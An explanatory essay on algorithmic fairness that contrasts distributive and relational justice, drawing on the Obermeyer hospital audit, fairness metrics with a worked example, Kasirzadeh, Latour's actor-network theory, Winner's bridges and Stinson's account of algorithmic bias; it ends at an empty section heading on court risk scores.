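# Algorithms as Participants in Social Relations, and What That Means for Justice

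## What it means to call an algorithm a distributor or a participant

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a field that draws on computer science, law and philosophy, study whether computer programs that score, rank or sort people treat them fairly. Banks use such programs to decide on loans, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most work in the field treats the program as a distributor and examines whether each group gets its fair share of benefits, such as loans or liberty, or of the program's mistakes. A smaller body of work argues that this is too narrow, because an algorithmic system, meaning a program together with its data, its users and the institution that runs it, is also a participant in the relations between people. On this view, the system can change who has power over whom and who falls under suspicion, and justice depends on those relations as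 well as on how benefits and mistakes are distributed.

### An audit that worked

One of the best-known successes of viewing algorithms as distributors comes from American hospitals. Many US health systems run programmes for patients with complicated illnesses that provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help in coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so the health systems rely on commercial software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, software of this type scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs and outputs of one such algorithm and the exact quantity it predicts, which outside researchers rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. A score above the 97th percentile automatically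 marked a patient for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the primary care doctor received some background data and a prompt to consider enrolment.

The software had no access to race. It used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medication and past costs, to predict what each patient would cost in the following year. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This is because Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although everyone in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical obstacles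 such as transport and childcare, and to the relationship between Black patients and the health system, where trust is lower and doctors may judge pain or intelligence differently.

The researchers ran a simulation to measure the misallocation. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illness that year, which no software could know beforehand, so the 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a corrected product would achieve. When the researchers trained new predictors, the Black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% for the one trained to predict total cost to 26.7% for the one trained to predict chronic conditions.

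The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. Together with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, while keeping the sample, input variables and training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

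The distributor view works about as well here as one could ask. The good was scarce, people widely agreed on who ought to get it, and researchers used measurement to find the fault and guide the repair. Still, the new target did not address the reasons less money is spent on equally sick Black patients. Another finding in the audit is harder to reconcile with the view that the algorithm simply hands out places. Doctors knew their patients and had a say in who enrolled. Yet 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, which the researchers' test could not distinguish from the 18.3% expected under a race-blind lottery among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each score band would have produced 26.9%. Administrative rules also shaped enrolment, so the doctors were only partly responsible for this result, but the score had evidently become part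 of how they dealt with their patients.

### Four metrics and a worked example

Researchers usually test shares with a fairness metric, a statistical condition on a model's outputs. Four of them recur.

The hospital audit examined calibration. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the predicted outcome at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. A stricter definition also requires that rate to match the score, so that seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. A score can be calibrated for one outcome and not another, so it matters which outcome is checked. The hospital software was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness.

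Error-rate parity requires the false positive rate, the false negative rate, or both to be the same in each group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the algorithm flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses.

The equal opportunity metric considers only the people who merit a benefit and requires that the same share of them receive it in every group. Kusner and Loftus, in a 2020 comment in *Nature* that Stoyanovich and Wood include in their course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, give the example of a lender that approves the same percentage of reliable borrowers with a disability as without one. They also note that if employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay, and the metric does not account for this.

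Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group receive the favourable decision, regardless of merit or outcome. US employment guidance uses a looser form, the 80% rule. For example, if 25% of applicants from the most successful group get offers, at least 20% of applicants from every other group should too.

These conditions conflict, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program sorts two groups of 100 defendants each into "flagged" and "not flagged". In both groups, 60% of those flagged and 20% of those not flagged reoffend, so a flag indicates the same likelihood of reoffending for a member of either group. The program flags 50 people in group A and 20 in group B.

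| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| Not flagged, do not reoffend | 40 | 64 |
| Share who reoffend (base rate) | 40% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 20/60 = 33% | 8/72 = 11% |
| False negative rate | 10/40 = 25% | 16/28 = 57% |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Demographic parity also fails, since 50% of group A is flagged and 20% of group B. If the benefit at stake is release, equal opportunity requires that people who would not reoffend go unflagged at the same rate in both groups, but the rates are 67% in group A and 89% in group B.

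Better engineering cannot remove the conflict, because it follows from arithmetic. Write *p* for the base rate, *v* for the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* mistaken ones. Correct flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and people who do not reoffend make up 1 − *p*. So:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − FNR)

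With *v* at 0.6 in both groups, the middle term is two thirds for both. The base rates differ, so the first term differs, and the two error rates cannot both match. They could match only if the base rates were equal or prediction were perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that two sets of computer scientists proved versions of this in 2016, after a public quarrel over COMPAS, a reoffending score that US courts use. The entry defines the false positive rate as a share of the people *flagged*, which is 40% for both groups in the example, so the conflict seems to vanish. But the complaint about unequal errors concerns the people who would not have reoffended, so they belong in the denominator.

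Which of these inequalities is an injury depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to detention, group A has the complaint, since its harmless members are jailed more often. If it leads to housing support or drug treatment, group B has the complaint, since 57% of its members who needed help did not get it, against 25% in group A. The figures in the table are the same in both cases, and the table does not record what a flag leads to. Some scholars conclude that the metrics deserve less attention than they get. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, finds "at best a nebulous relationship" between statistical properties and what happens to people. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues that nearly all the prominent metrics equalise some form of accuracy, which is far from equal justice. The hospital case is a reason not to take this conclusion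 too far, since changing the prediction target there could move many sick people up the list.

### Shares and standing

The metrics rest on a theory of distributive justice, though computer scientists do not always state it. Distributive justice is the right division of benefits and burdens among people. Its most influential modern theorist is the American philosopher John Rawls. In outline, Rawls held that just institutions secure the same basic liberties for everyone, including the liberty to take part in politics. He accepted inequalities of income and position only if people with equal talent and drive have equal prospects whatever their background, and only if the inequalities benefit the worst off.

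Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, draws on a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan to link such theories to three metrics, all of which concern how much of something each group gets. Calibration fits a thin, meritocratic idea of opportunity, in which people with similar qualifications should have similar chances. Error-rate parity fits the idea that burdens, here the burden of being misjudged, should fall equally. Demographic parity comes closest to Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, but that principle concerns schools and other basic institutions and gives little direct guidance to someone building a model.

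Relational justice requires that people stand to one another as equals, without domination or inferior status. The two works that did most to establish this view are Iris Marion Young's 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference* and Elizabeth Anderson's 1999 article "What Is the Point of Equality?" Young described injustice as domination, which keeps people from having a say over the conditions in which they act, and oppression, which keeps them from developing and using their abilities. Anderson argued that egalitarians had focused so much on dividing goods that they had lost sight of their aim, a community in which nobody is anybody's inferior. She later distinguished three kinds of hierarchy. In hierarchies of esteem, public stereotypes stigmatise a group; in hierarchies of standing, institutions routinely give a group's interests less weight; and in hierarchies of domination,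 some people are subject to the unaccountable authority of others.

The contrast is clearest in harms that involve no scarce good. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and Kong cites translation engines that translate "She is a doctor" and "He is a nurse" into Turkish and back as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". The translation itself doesn't deprive anyone of a job or a loan. Kong also discusses airport body scanners that require staff to press a button for male or female before each scan. A nonbinary traveller often sets off the alarm whichever button the officer chooses, and then has to be searched. The lost time is hardly the main wrong, though it could be counted as a burden. Kong concludes that distributive equality explains why it is wrong to withhold opportunities but not why it is wrong to demean people, so an adequate theory needs both kinds of equality.

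The distinction between distributor and participant is not sharp. Rawls's first concern was equal liberty, which is hard to describe as a share. Naudts and Vedder, in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, treat Rawls's theory as both procedural and substantive before they present a relational critique of its concern with outcomes. Anderson's hierarchies of standing are partly about who gets what. The hospital's misallocation had a relational history, since mistrust and poor treatment had lowered the spending figures from which the software learned. Because the software used spending as a measure of need, it rated patients who had received less care as needing less.

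### What Kasirzadeh claims, and what an "actor" is

*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) applies Young's criticism to software. Its main argument concerns structural injustice, meaning systematic disadvantage that many people produce while mostly acting within accepted rules. The first practical consequence Kasirzadeh draws is that researchers should stop regarding algorithms as "mere distributors of computational or material goods", such as accurate predictions (computational) or jobs (material). Kasirzadeh wants researchers to see them instead as "participants, doers, and actors embedded in complex social relations and dynamics".

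The view that algorithms are participants combines several claims that need different kinds of support. One is that algorithms are not neutral, because people build them for institutions, with particular values and particular data. The hospital case supports this, since the choice of cost as a target looked technical but determined who got care. But a defender of the distributor view can also accept this claim. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of target perhaps the most important decision in building a predictor, yet they address only questions of allocation.

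A further claim is that algorithms not only distribute things but also alter how people relate to one another, such as how a doctor sees a patient or what an employee dares to refuse. Whether this is true is a factual question that has to be settled for each system. It may be true of a score that a doctor reads before an appointment but not of a program that assigns lockers.

The last claim, that justice must be judged accordingly, does not follow from facts about software alone. Someone could accept that a program changes the relations between people and still hold that justice concerns only the resulting shares. The claim also needs a premise from Young or Anderson, that domination and inferior standing are unjust in themselves. Kasirzadeh supplies this premise and treats distributive and structural justice as complementary, so the metrics still have a role.

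This still leaves open what it means to call an algorithm an actor. Kasirzadeh uses "participants", "doers" and "actors" together without defining each term, and the everyday use of "agent" conflates at least three ideas.

A *difference-maker* is anything, human or not, whose presence changes what others do, even if it has no mind or intentions. The hospital score is a difference-maker because it prompts a doctor to consider one patient but not another, and so is the ticket machine in the waiting room. If this is what "actor" means, Kasirzadeh's claim is almost undeniable, and its value is that it gives investigators a reason to examine the doctor, the patient and the score together, as well as the list of places.

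A *social agent* also responds to social norms and intervenes in dealings between people, as a mediator does, or a receptionist who decides that someone in distress should go first. The hospital score does not do this, since it would stay the same even if the patient or the whole ward protested that it was unfair. Other software may come closer, so in this sense the claim is substantial, but it holds only for some systems and not for algorithms in general.

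A *moral agent* is something that people can properly hold responsible and blame. Calling an algorithm a moral agent would be a very strong claim, and there is good reason to resist it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Linda Eggert's point that machines have no moral duties and lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. Kasirzadeh does not seem to intend this reading either. In the paper's central example, the responsible parties are the owners and designers of the algorithm, the firm and its employees, and the closing pages describe algorithms as "powerful tools with a range of uses". Blaming the software would also work against the paper's proposal to make powerful institutions answer for the structures they help to sustain.

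If most systems are actors only in the sense that they make a difference, a sceptic may wonder what "actor" adds to "tool with social effects". The best answer is probably that "tool" suggests effects that somebody intended. No one at the hospital or the manufacturer appears to have wanted sicker Black patients to wait behind healthier White ones. That outcome came from a combination of insurance records, a reasonable-looking target, a cut-off and busy doctors. Together they formed a sociotechnical system, an arrangement of people, rules and machines whose effects nobody can attribute to any one part alone. Calling the machine an "actor" is one way to recognise it as a working part of such a system, but there are other ways, and the case for judging relations as well as shares does not depend on the word.

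### How the field divides

*Beyond Distributions* (Wegner, Decker and Leicht-Scholten, 2024) aims to review the relational work systematically. It adopts a rough three-wave history that Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed in 2020. The first wave produced ethical principles and guidelines, and the second produced mathematical metrics. The third, which is still forming, focuses on power and on algorithms as parts of social systems. The paper lists questions that a purely distributive framework tends to leave out, such as how power shifts between an institution and the people it makes decisions about when it starts using software, and how the software affects the recruiter who has to work with it.

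Wegner and colleagues' preliminary results include the complaint that metrics force fluid things, such as gender identity, into fixed categories. Other complaints are that work on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups compares ever smaller subgroups and reveals little about the systems that disadvantage them, and that the whole discussion relies heavily on Western assumptions. Wegner and colleagues built their search terms from theories of relational equality and added technical words such as "machine learning", so the search was bound to find relational papers. The results can therefore show what such authors worry about, but not how much of the field has moved their way or whether the third wave is relational at heart, as hypothesized. Wegner and colleagues also concede that there is little guidance for practice, which some authors blame on the field's tendency to rule out problems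 without a clear solution.

Other scholars divide justice differently. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) uses three categories from organisational research: distributive justice concerns outcomes, procedural justice concerns how decisions are made, and interactional justice concerns whether people are treated and represented fairly. Interactional justice would cover much of what relational theorists care about, even if the software is not called a participant. A chapter titled *Fairness* argues that the remedy for algorithmic bias depends on whether the problem is one of fairness or of another kind of justice, and it treats calibration as a compelling measure of fairness. On this view, a calibrated score can be fair even if its use is unjust.

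*Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, 2026) poses the sharpest challenge to this contrast. It distinguishes six conceptions of justice: capitalist, socialist, utilitarian, communitarian, one based on fundamental rights, and one it calls social justice, which centres on marginalised groups being able to voice their needs and have them met. It compares them by what people receive, who receives it, and on what basis. Structural injustice, Young's own idea, is placed under social justice. But the paper treats all six as conceptions of *distributive* justice, with recognition and participation counted as goods alongside money and well-being.

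Young's followers would object to treating a say in decisions as one more good to distribute. Kasirzadeh argues that thinking of injustice in terms of goods partly hides the processes and relations that keep producing it. Power is also hard to divide into shares, since one person's power over another exists only between the two of them. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka can fairly reply that a demand for "equitable" participation already raises the question of how much say each person should have, and on what grounds. The choice between these views affects what anyone examining a system has to look for. The hospital's auditors could add having a say to their list of goods and count which patients got a hearing, but if it is a relation, they would have to find out what happens when a patient disputes the score and whether the doctor feels free to agree with the patient.

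## Why a door closer and a speed bump were counted as actors

The idea that something without a mind can be an actor is older than the debate about algorithms. It comes from actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour developed in the early 1980s at the École des Mines, an engineering school in Paris, together with the British sociologist John Law. They studied how scientific facts and machines come to hold groups of people together. Their rule was to describe people and things in the same terms, without deciding in advance which of them made the difference. They called this generalised symmetry, and Latour's best-known illustration of it is a door.

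### The door at La Villette

*Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992) starts with a handwritten note on the door of a Paris building one freezing February day: "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". The "groom" was an automatic door closer that had broken.

Latour works out what a device does by imagining it gone and listing what people would have to do instead. Without a door, people would have to knock a hole in the wall to enter, then brick it up again to keep out the cold, the noise and the rats. With a hinged door, they only have to push gently. Latour uses the word "delegation" for handing a task or a rule from a person to a device, or back again.

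Hinges do not make people shut the door behind them. The building's managers could try to train every visitor, or they could hire a porter and train one person instead of hundreds. But the job is dull and badly paid, and if the porter falls asleep, the door stays open. Even a porter who has been reliable for two months may fail on the sixty-second day, so the porter always needs supervision, whereas a hinge only needs to be fitted and oiled.

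A strong spring closes the door every time, but it slams it. Regulars learn to go through fast and keep their distance from the person in front, while newcomers get bloody noses. Latour uses Akrich's term *prescription* for the behaviour that a device imposes on its users. A weak spring would not injure anyone, but it would leave the door half open. The hydraulic closer avoids both problems with a piston that stores energy from each person's push and releases it slowly. Each visitor has to supply that energy, and Latour's grandmother and small nephews were not strong enough to get in unaided. The closer also hinders anyone carrying furniture or parcels, usually people in lower-paid work.

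A check of the distribution would show who gets through the door and with how much effort, including that the burden falls on the old, the very young and people carrying heavy loads. It could easily miss a change in the grandmother's position. She may enter the building as often as before, but she now has to wait for a stranger to hold the door, and nobody decided that she should depend on strangers.

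People can also reverse delegation. When the door closer broke, the note on the door made closing it the visitors' job again. People wedge doors open with a foot, and Latour had a mechanic disconnect the sensor that made his car sound an alarm until he buckled his seat belt.

### The speed bump and the gun

The door closer takes over a chore, but a device can also take over enforcing a rule. *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter in Latour's 1999 book, describes a speed bump on a university campus. The French call it a sleeping policeman. Drivers who obey a road sign slow down out of concern for the students, whereas at the bump they slow down to protect their car's suspension. The chancellor, watching from her window, sees the cars slow down either way.

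The speed bump changes how people deal with one another. Drivers no longer have to care about the students or accept the rule to slow down, and they have nobody to argue with. A police officer could wave an ambulance through, but the bump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. It is a difference-maker but not a social agent, because it cannot recognise a good reason for an exception.

Latour's other example is a pair of American slogans about guns. Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association answers that people kill people. Taken literally, the first slogan means that the weapon turns a decent citizen into a killer. The second means that the gun is a neutral tool for carrying out what its owner already wanted to do, and only makes a killing quicker. Latour objects that under both slogans, the person and the gun already have a fixed character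 before they come together.

Latour starts with an angry person who has a goal, such as hurting someone, but lacks the means. The person picks up a gun, and together they can do things neither could do separately. The goal may stay the same, in which case the gun was just a tool. But someone who only wanted to injure may, with a gun in hand, want to kill. The gun has changed too, from an object in a drawer to a weapon pointed at somebody. Latour concludes that the actor is the pair, a "citizen-gun", and he calls each member of such a pair, human or not, an *actant*.

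This is a convincing account of what a person becomes able to do in a moment of anger. Latour also suggests that holding a gun changes what people want, but that is an empirical claim, and he supports it with an anecdote rather than data. Still, the example shows that we don't have to choose between the slogans. If a shooting requires both a person and a gun, a legislature can act on either one without first deciding which of them "really" kills.

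Latour deliberately means very little by "actor". His 1992 essay defines actors as "entities that do things", and in the 1999 chapter he denies that he aims to extend subjectivity to things. The door closer has no wishes, and the note about a strike is a joke, though Latour enjoys it so much that readers can forget this. One claim in the chapter does go further, that the various actants must share responsibility for the action. This follows from the example if it means that the gun was among the causes, but not if it means that the gun deserves some of the blame, and Latour doesn't distinguish the two meanings.

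### Winner's bridges

Latour says little about who gains from a device. The American political theorist Langdon Winner addressed that question in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and argues that artefacts can have politics in two ways. Some designs settle a dispute within a community. Other technologies require a certain kind of political relationship, or at least fit one much better than others. The atom bomb, for instance, needs a strict chain of command under any government, while solar power suits local control without requiring it.

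Winner's most famous example of a design that settles a dispute is about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, New York, some with nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s, supposedly had them built low so that twelve-foot buses could not use his parkways. This would have kept most poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, from reaching his showpiece park at Jones Beach, while white car owners could still drive there. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

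In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) re-examined the evidence and found it thin. Caro's account of the motive rests on two interviews conducted decades later, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and drawn his own conclusion. Parkways across the country already barred buses and lorries, apparently with one exception, so higher bridges would not have let the buses in. Other roads also led to the beaches. Jones Beach still stayed white, but the price of travel may have mattered more than the bridges. Moses told the mayor in 1951 that an 80-cent one-way fare was keeping low-income families away.

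The story has since regained some support. The historian Thomas Campanella, who had long doubted it, tested it in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, he compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time, and Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. These figures are evidence against the idea that Moses was only following standard practice, but they don't show why he departed from it. The bus ban doesn't settle the question of his motive either, because a later commissioner could repeal the ban far more easily than raise the bridges.

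If the story is false, Winner's broader argument loses its most memorable illustration but little else, because he gives other cases, some of which involve no plot. For most of the twentieth century, American buses, buildings and pavements shut many disabled people out of public life, which Winner attributes to neglect rather than intent. His more detailed case is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000 and was economical only on very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner cites two people who studied the controversy and concluded that the inventors had not wanted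 to concentrate the industry.

An audit of shares would count the lost jobs and the growers' savings. It might miss that a farmworker who fell out with one grower now had far fewer others to turn to, which presumably weakened the position of those who kept their jobs.

Joerges argues instead that the power people see in built things comes from authorisation, the rules about who may use a thing and who may change it, rather than from their form. This explains the parkways well, since the ban would have kept buses off whatever the height of the bridges. As a general claim it goes too far, because form can matter whatever the rules are. Joerges himself repeats the report that a bus trying to pass under one of the bridges would be torn open, and a permit would not have prevented that. The harvester's effect also came partly from its size and cost.

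### The case for neutral tools

Many engineers and philosophers would accept all of these facts and still say that artefacts are neutral. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this view in a 2014 essay that takes its title from the gun lobby's slogan. Pitt holds that people have values and act on them, but that artefacts contain none. Someone looking for a value in the drawings for one of Moses's overpasses could point to the figure for its height, but on this view a height is not a value. If the value is supposed to come from the designers' decisions, the difficulty is that many designers made many decisions, reflecting different values, and nothing in the concrete shows which of those values it contains. On this view, someone who objects to an overpass should complain to the people who ordered it.

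Pitt is right that nobody will find a value in the concrete. But "neutral" can mean two things. It can mean that an artefact has no attitudes of its own, which neither Winner nor Latour needs to deny. It can also mean that a design favours no one until somebody puts it to good or bad use, so moral judgement can wait until then. The hydraulic door closer is a counterexample to this second claim. Nobody misuses it, and everybody who pushes the door has the same innocent purpose, but the grandmother is still stuck outside. The test with the drawings would also make every statute neutral, since nobody could point to a value in the ink. Yet people rightly call some statutes unjust before any official has applied them. Winner also compares technical innovations to acts of legislation, because both set a framework that lasts for generations.

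A defender of neutrality can fairly reply that unequal effects are not enough to show that an artefact carries values, since a steep hill is also harder on the old and nobody calls hills political. The claim therefore has to include human choice. A flight of steps differs from a hill because someone chose it when a ramp was possible, and someone could still replace it. So "the steps favour the able-bodied" is shorthand for a choice among designs that treat people differently, and the responsibility stays with whoever made that choice or let it stand. Pitt could largely accept this version of the claim.

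The same dispute arises over software, where defenders of neutrality usually say that algorithms are mathematics and only data can be biased. Stinson (2022) argues against this in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a paper named after a slogan from British school-leavers' protests. Stinson separates the question of who is responsible for a bias from the question of where in the system it sits, which people often confuse. Researchers may be blameless and still produce a biased model, and bias may enter when they choose the problem, collect the data, design the algorithm, build the model or put it to use. Stinson also defines "algorithm" narrowly, as a set of rules for carrying out a particular task. This definition excludes both bare logic, which could hardly be biased, and the whole system with its institution, which obviously can be.

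Alphabetical order is one such rule. In the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classes, but could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, so there was no error in the data to fix. Stinson once supervised an exam in which the same rule had put about 80 students with Z surnames, nearly all of them Asian, in one hall. They had the same desks and lighting as everyone else, so the rule did them no harm.

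The other example comes from a standard technique called *k*-means, which divides data points into *k* clusters and places a centre in each so that the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centre is as small as possible. Imagine a health authority that uses it to site two clinics along a straight road. Fifty people live at kilometre 0, fifty at kilometre 10 and five at kilometre 20. One candidate plan puts a clinic at kilometre 5 for the hundred and another at kilometre 20 for the five. The total is then 100 × 5² = 2,500. If the clinics go at kilometre 0 and kilometre 10.9 instead, the total is about 455:

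50 × 0² + 50 × 0.9² + 5 × 9.1² ≈ 455

The technique therefore picks the second plan. The five outlying people travel 9.1 kilometres, and everyone else travels less than one. The data are correct and complete, and the result follows entirely from the decision to minimise a total.

Stinson reports that a research team altered this objective so that a small, distant group gets a centre of its own. It is debatable whether this is better for the clinics, since a hundred people would travel further for the sake of five. But the debate is about how to weigh the many against the few, and choosing the original formula had already settled that question in favour of the many. Stinson makes the same point about the common practice of maximising average accuracy, which in Winner's terms is strongly compatible with putting the majority first. The hospital software audited by Obermeyer and colleagues is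 similar, since its main fault came from the decision to predict cost.

Even so, not every skewed rule is an injustice. Stinson borrows three conditions for calling a thing oppressive: its bias matches that of an existing system of oppression, that system helped to produce it, and it helps to keep the system going. The protests were about a case that seems to meet all three. In 2020 the pandemic cancelled A-level exams, which decide university places in much of the UK, and officials used a model to adjust the grades that teachers had given. The model tied each pupil's grade so closely to the school's past results that a school that had never had an A* pupil could not have one now. On average, pupils at state schools in poor areas lost grades and pupils at private schools gained them. Stinson is certain that the case meets the first and third conditions, and thinks it likely meets the second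 because the designers had apparently not considered that a brilliant pupil might attend a struggling school.

### Agency as an effect of arrangements

In *Agencies in Technology Design*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman begins with the arrangement of people and things and treats the capacity to act as one of its effects, whereas Latour's stories begin with separate characters, a person and a gun, and then join them. Suchman draws on a study by Dawn Goodwin that follows patients through anaesthesia. A patient arrives breathing unaided. As the drugs take hold, a combination of staff, machines and routines takes over the work of keeping the patient alive, step by step, and afterwards the work passes back to the patient. Who and what can do each part of the work changes, though the ventilator never becomes a person or the patient a thing.

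Suchman's own fieldwork includes a civil engineer laying out a road on a computer. The drawing on the screen leaves out most of what matters about the site. The engineer can work with it because she has walked the ground, read the documents and talked to the people involved. The software lets her bring all of this together in one place, so the ability to lay out the road this way depends on both her and the program.

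The theory behind this comes largely from Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist philosopher, who took it from the quantum physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr's example was a person in a dark room with a stick. The person treats the stick as part of their body when they grip it firmly to feel their way, but as the object being explored when they hold it loosely and run a finger along it. Barad calls the line between observer and object a "cut" and argues that practices create it and that it does not already exist in nature. Suchman applies the idea to people and machines, arguing that where the person ends and the machine begins depends on what people are doing and who gets to describe it.

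Where we draw the boundary of an actor matters for justice because it can leave people out. In keyhole surgery, cameras and monitors replace the surgeon's direct view into the body, and nurses do much of the work of keeping the equipment aligned. Margun Aanestad found that this work became more central to the operation but stayed at the edge of what others in the theatre saw. If someone counts only "the surgeon and the new technology", their account of who did what omits the nurses, and the argument about who deserves credit or pay probably does too.

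Barad argues that people must still be accountable when agency belongs to the whole arrangement, because people draw the cuts and the cuts have consequences. Suchman adds that an account of how people and machines depend on each other must also describe how they differ. Neither offers much of a test for choosing between cuts. An investigator who draws the line around the software will find design faults, while one who also includes the staff will find habits and workloads. Suchman gives good reasons to try both, but no way to decide which finding should weigh more when they conflict.

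### Objections from within the field

Some of the toughest critics of actor-network theory were close colleagues. In a 1992 essay called *Epistemological Chicken*, the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Steven Yearley criticized Callon's study of an attempt to restock the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. Callon had described the scallops in the same terms as the fishermen and the biologists, as parties that might or might not cooperate. Collins and Yearley asked how a sociologist could know what scallops do. Either the sociologist relies on the biologists, and the supposedly radical method returns authority to scientists, or the sociologist has no evidence. They also complained that the new vocabulary changed little in the story. Callon and Latour replied in the same volume that they were not crediting scallops with intentions. They wanted to avoid deciding in advance what counts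 as social and what as natural, because that boundary was part of what they were studying.

The reply addresses the charge of mysticism but not the worry about evidence. That worry hardly matters for a door closer, since anyone can watch it work.

Winner's complaint was about power. His 1993 essay *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* attacked a broad group of scholars, Latour and Callon among them, for describing in fine detail how a technology came about while ignoring what it then did to people. He argued that a researcher who follows the actors will follow those who have a say in the technology and overlook those who never had one. An actor-network theorist can answer that power itself needs explaining, and that it consists of many small delegations like the ones at the door. Latour does notice the people who cannot push the door open, but he describes the closer as a success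 on condition that people "agree to ignore" those it excludes. The phrase is plainly ironic, but nothing in the method forbids ignoring them. Calling their exclusion wrong requires a premise about equality, such as the one Kasirzadeh takes from Young.

Monica Casper, a sociologist who studied experimental surgery on fetuses, raised the most practical objection in 1994. In the hospitals where she worked, treating the fetus as an agent and a patient went along with treating the pregnant woman as its surroundings. Casper concluded that calling something an agent is a political act with winners and losers, and that scholars who attribute agency to nonhumans risk drawing attention away from the people who should answer for what happens. Suchman's insistence on the differences between people and machines partly answers this objection. So does Stinson's separation of the two questions, since an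 investigator can locate a fault in a device and still hold its makers responsible for it. Latour's remark about shared responsibility does not help. Casper's warning is a good reason to say "difference-maker" when that is all one means, and it applies especially when a company would like to blame its software.

### From springs to software

Some features of learned models, which are programs that derive their rules from examples, make the case for treating them as participants stronger than it was for a door closer.

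The word "tool" fits a learned model even less well than it fits a door closer. Everyone has to push hard against the closer's spring and then move quickly, and an observer can state that rule. A learned model can treat each person differently, and often nobody has written down the rule it follows. Its engineers chose the objective and the examples, but they may be unable to say why it ranked one applicant above another.

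People also find it harder to resist an algorithm than a door closer. Someone pushing a stiff door can feel the resistance, knows where it comes from and can wedge the door open, but someone with a low score may not even know that the score exists. Collins and Yearley's worry about evidence hardly applied to the door closer, but it is serious for algorithms because outsiders often have to rely on the company's word for what its model does.

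Models can also change the data they learn from, whereas a door closer does not become stiffer when fewer old people use the door. Many recommendation services suggest what similar users have liked. As Stinson explains, a new film has no ratings, so the service does not recommend it, while a popular film gets more recommendations and therefore more ratings.

For relational justice, the most important difference between a model and a door closer may be that the model describes people. A door closer resists everyone's push and leaves no record, while a model attaches a score to a named person, and a doctor or an employer reads that score before meeting the person.

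Some points about simpler devices also hold for algorithms. A model with billions of parameters, like a spring, feels no remorse for a mistake, and learning from examples does not make it something that people can sensibly blame. Whether software that converses and bargains responds to social norms is a separate question that the size of the model does not settle. Unequal effects still need an argument to show that they are unjust. Joerges's point about authorisation applies better to software than to bridges, because a score has no force until an institution acts on it, while a low bridge blocks a twelve-foot bus whatever the parks commissioner orders. When officials gave up the adjusted A-level grades after days of protest in 2020, the model would still have produced the same numbers, but they no longer decided who went to university.

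## Risk scores in court and the judges who use them

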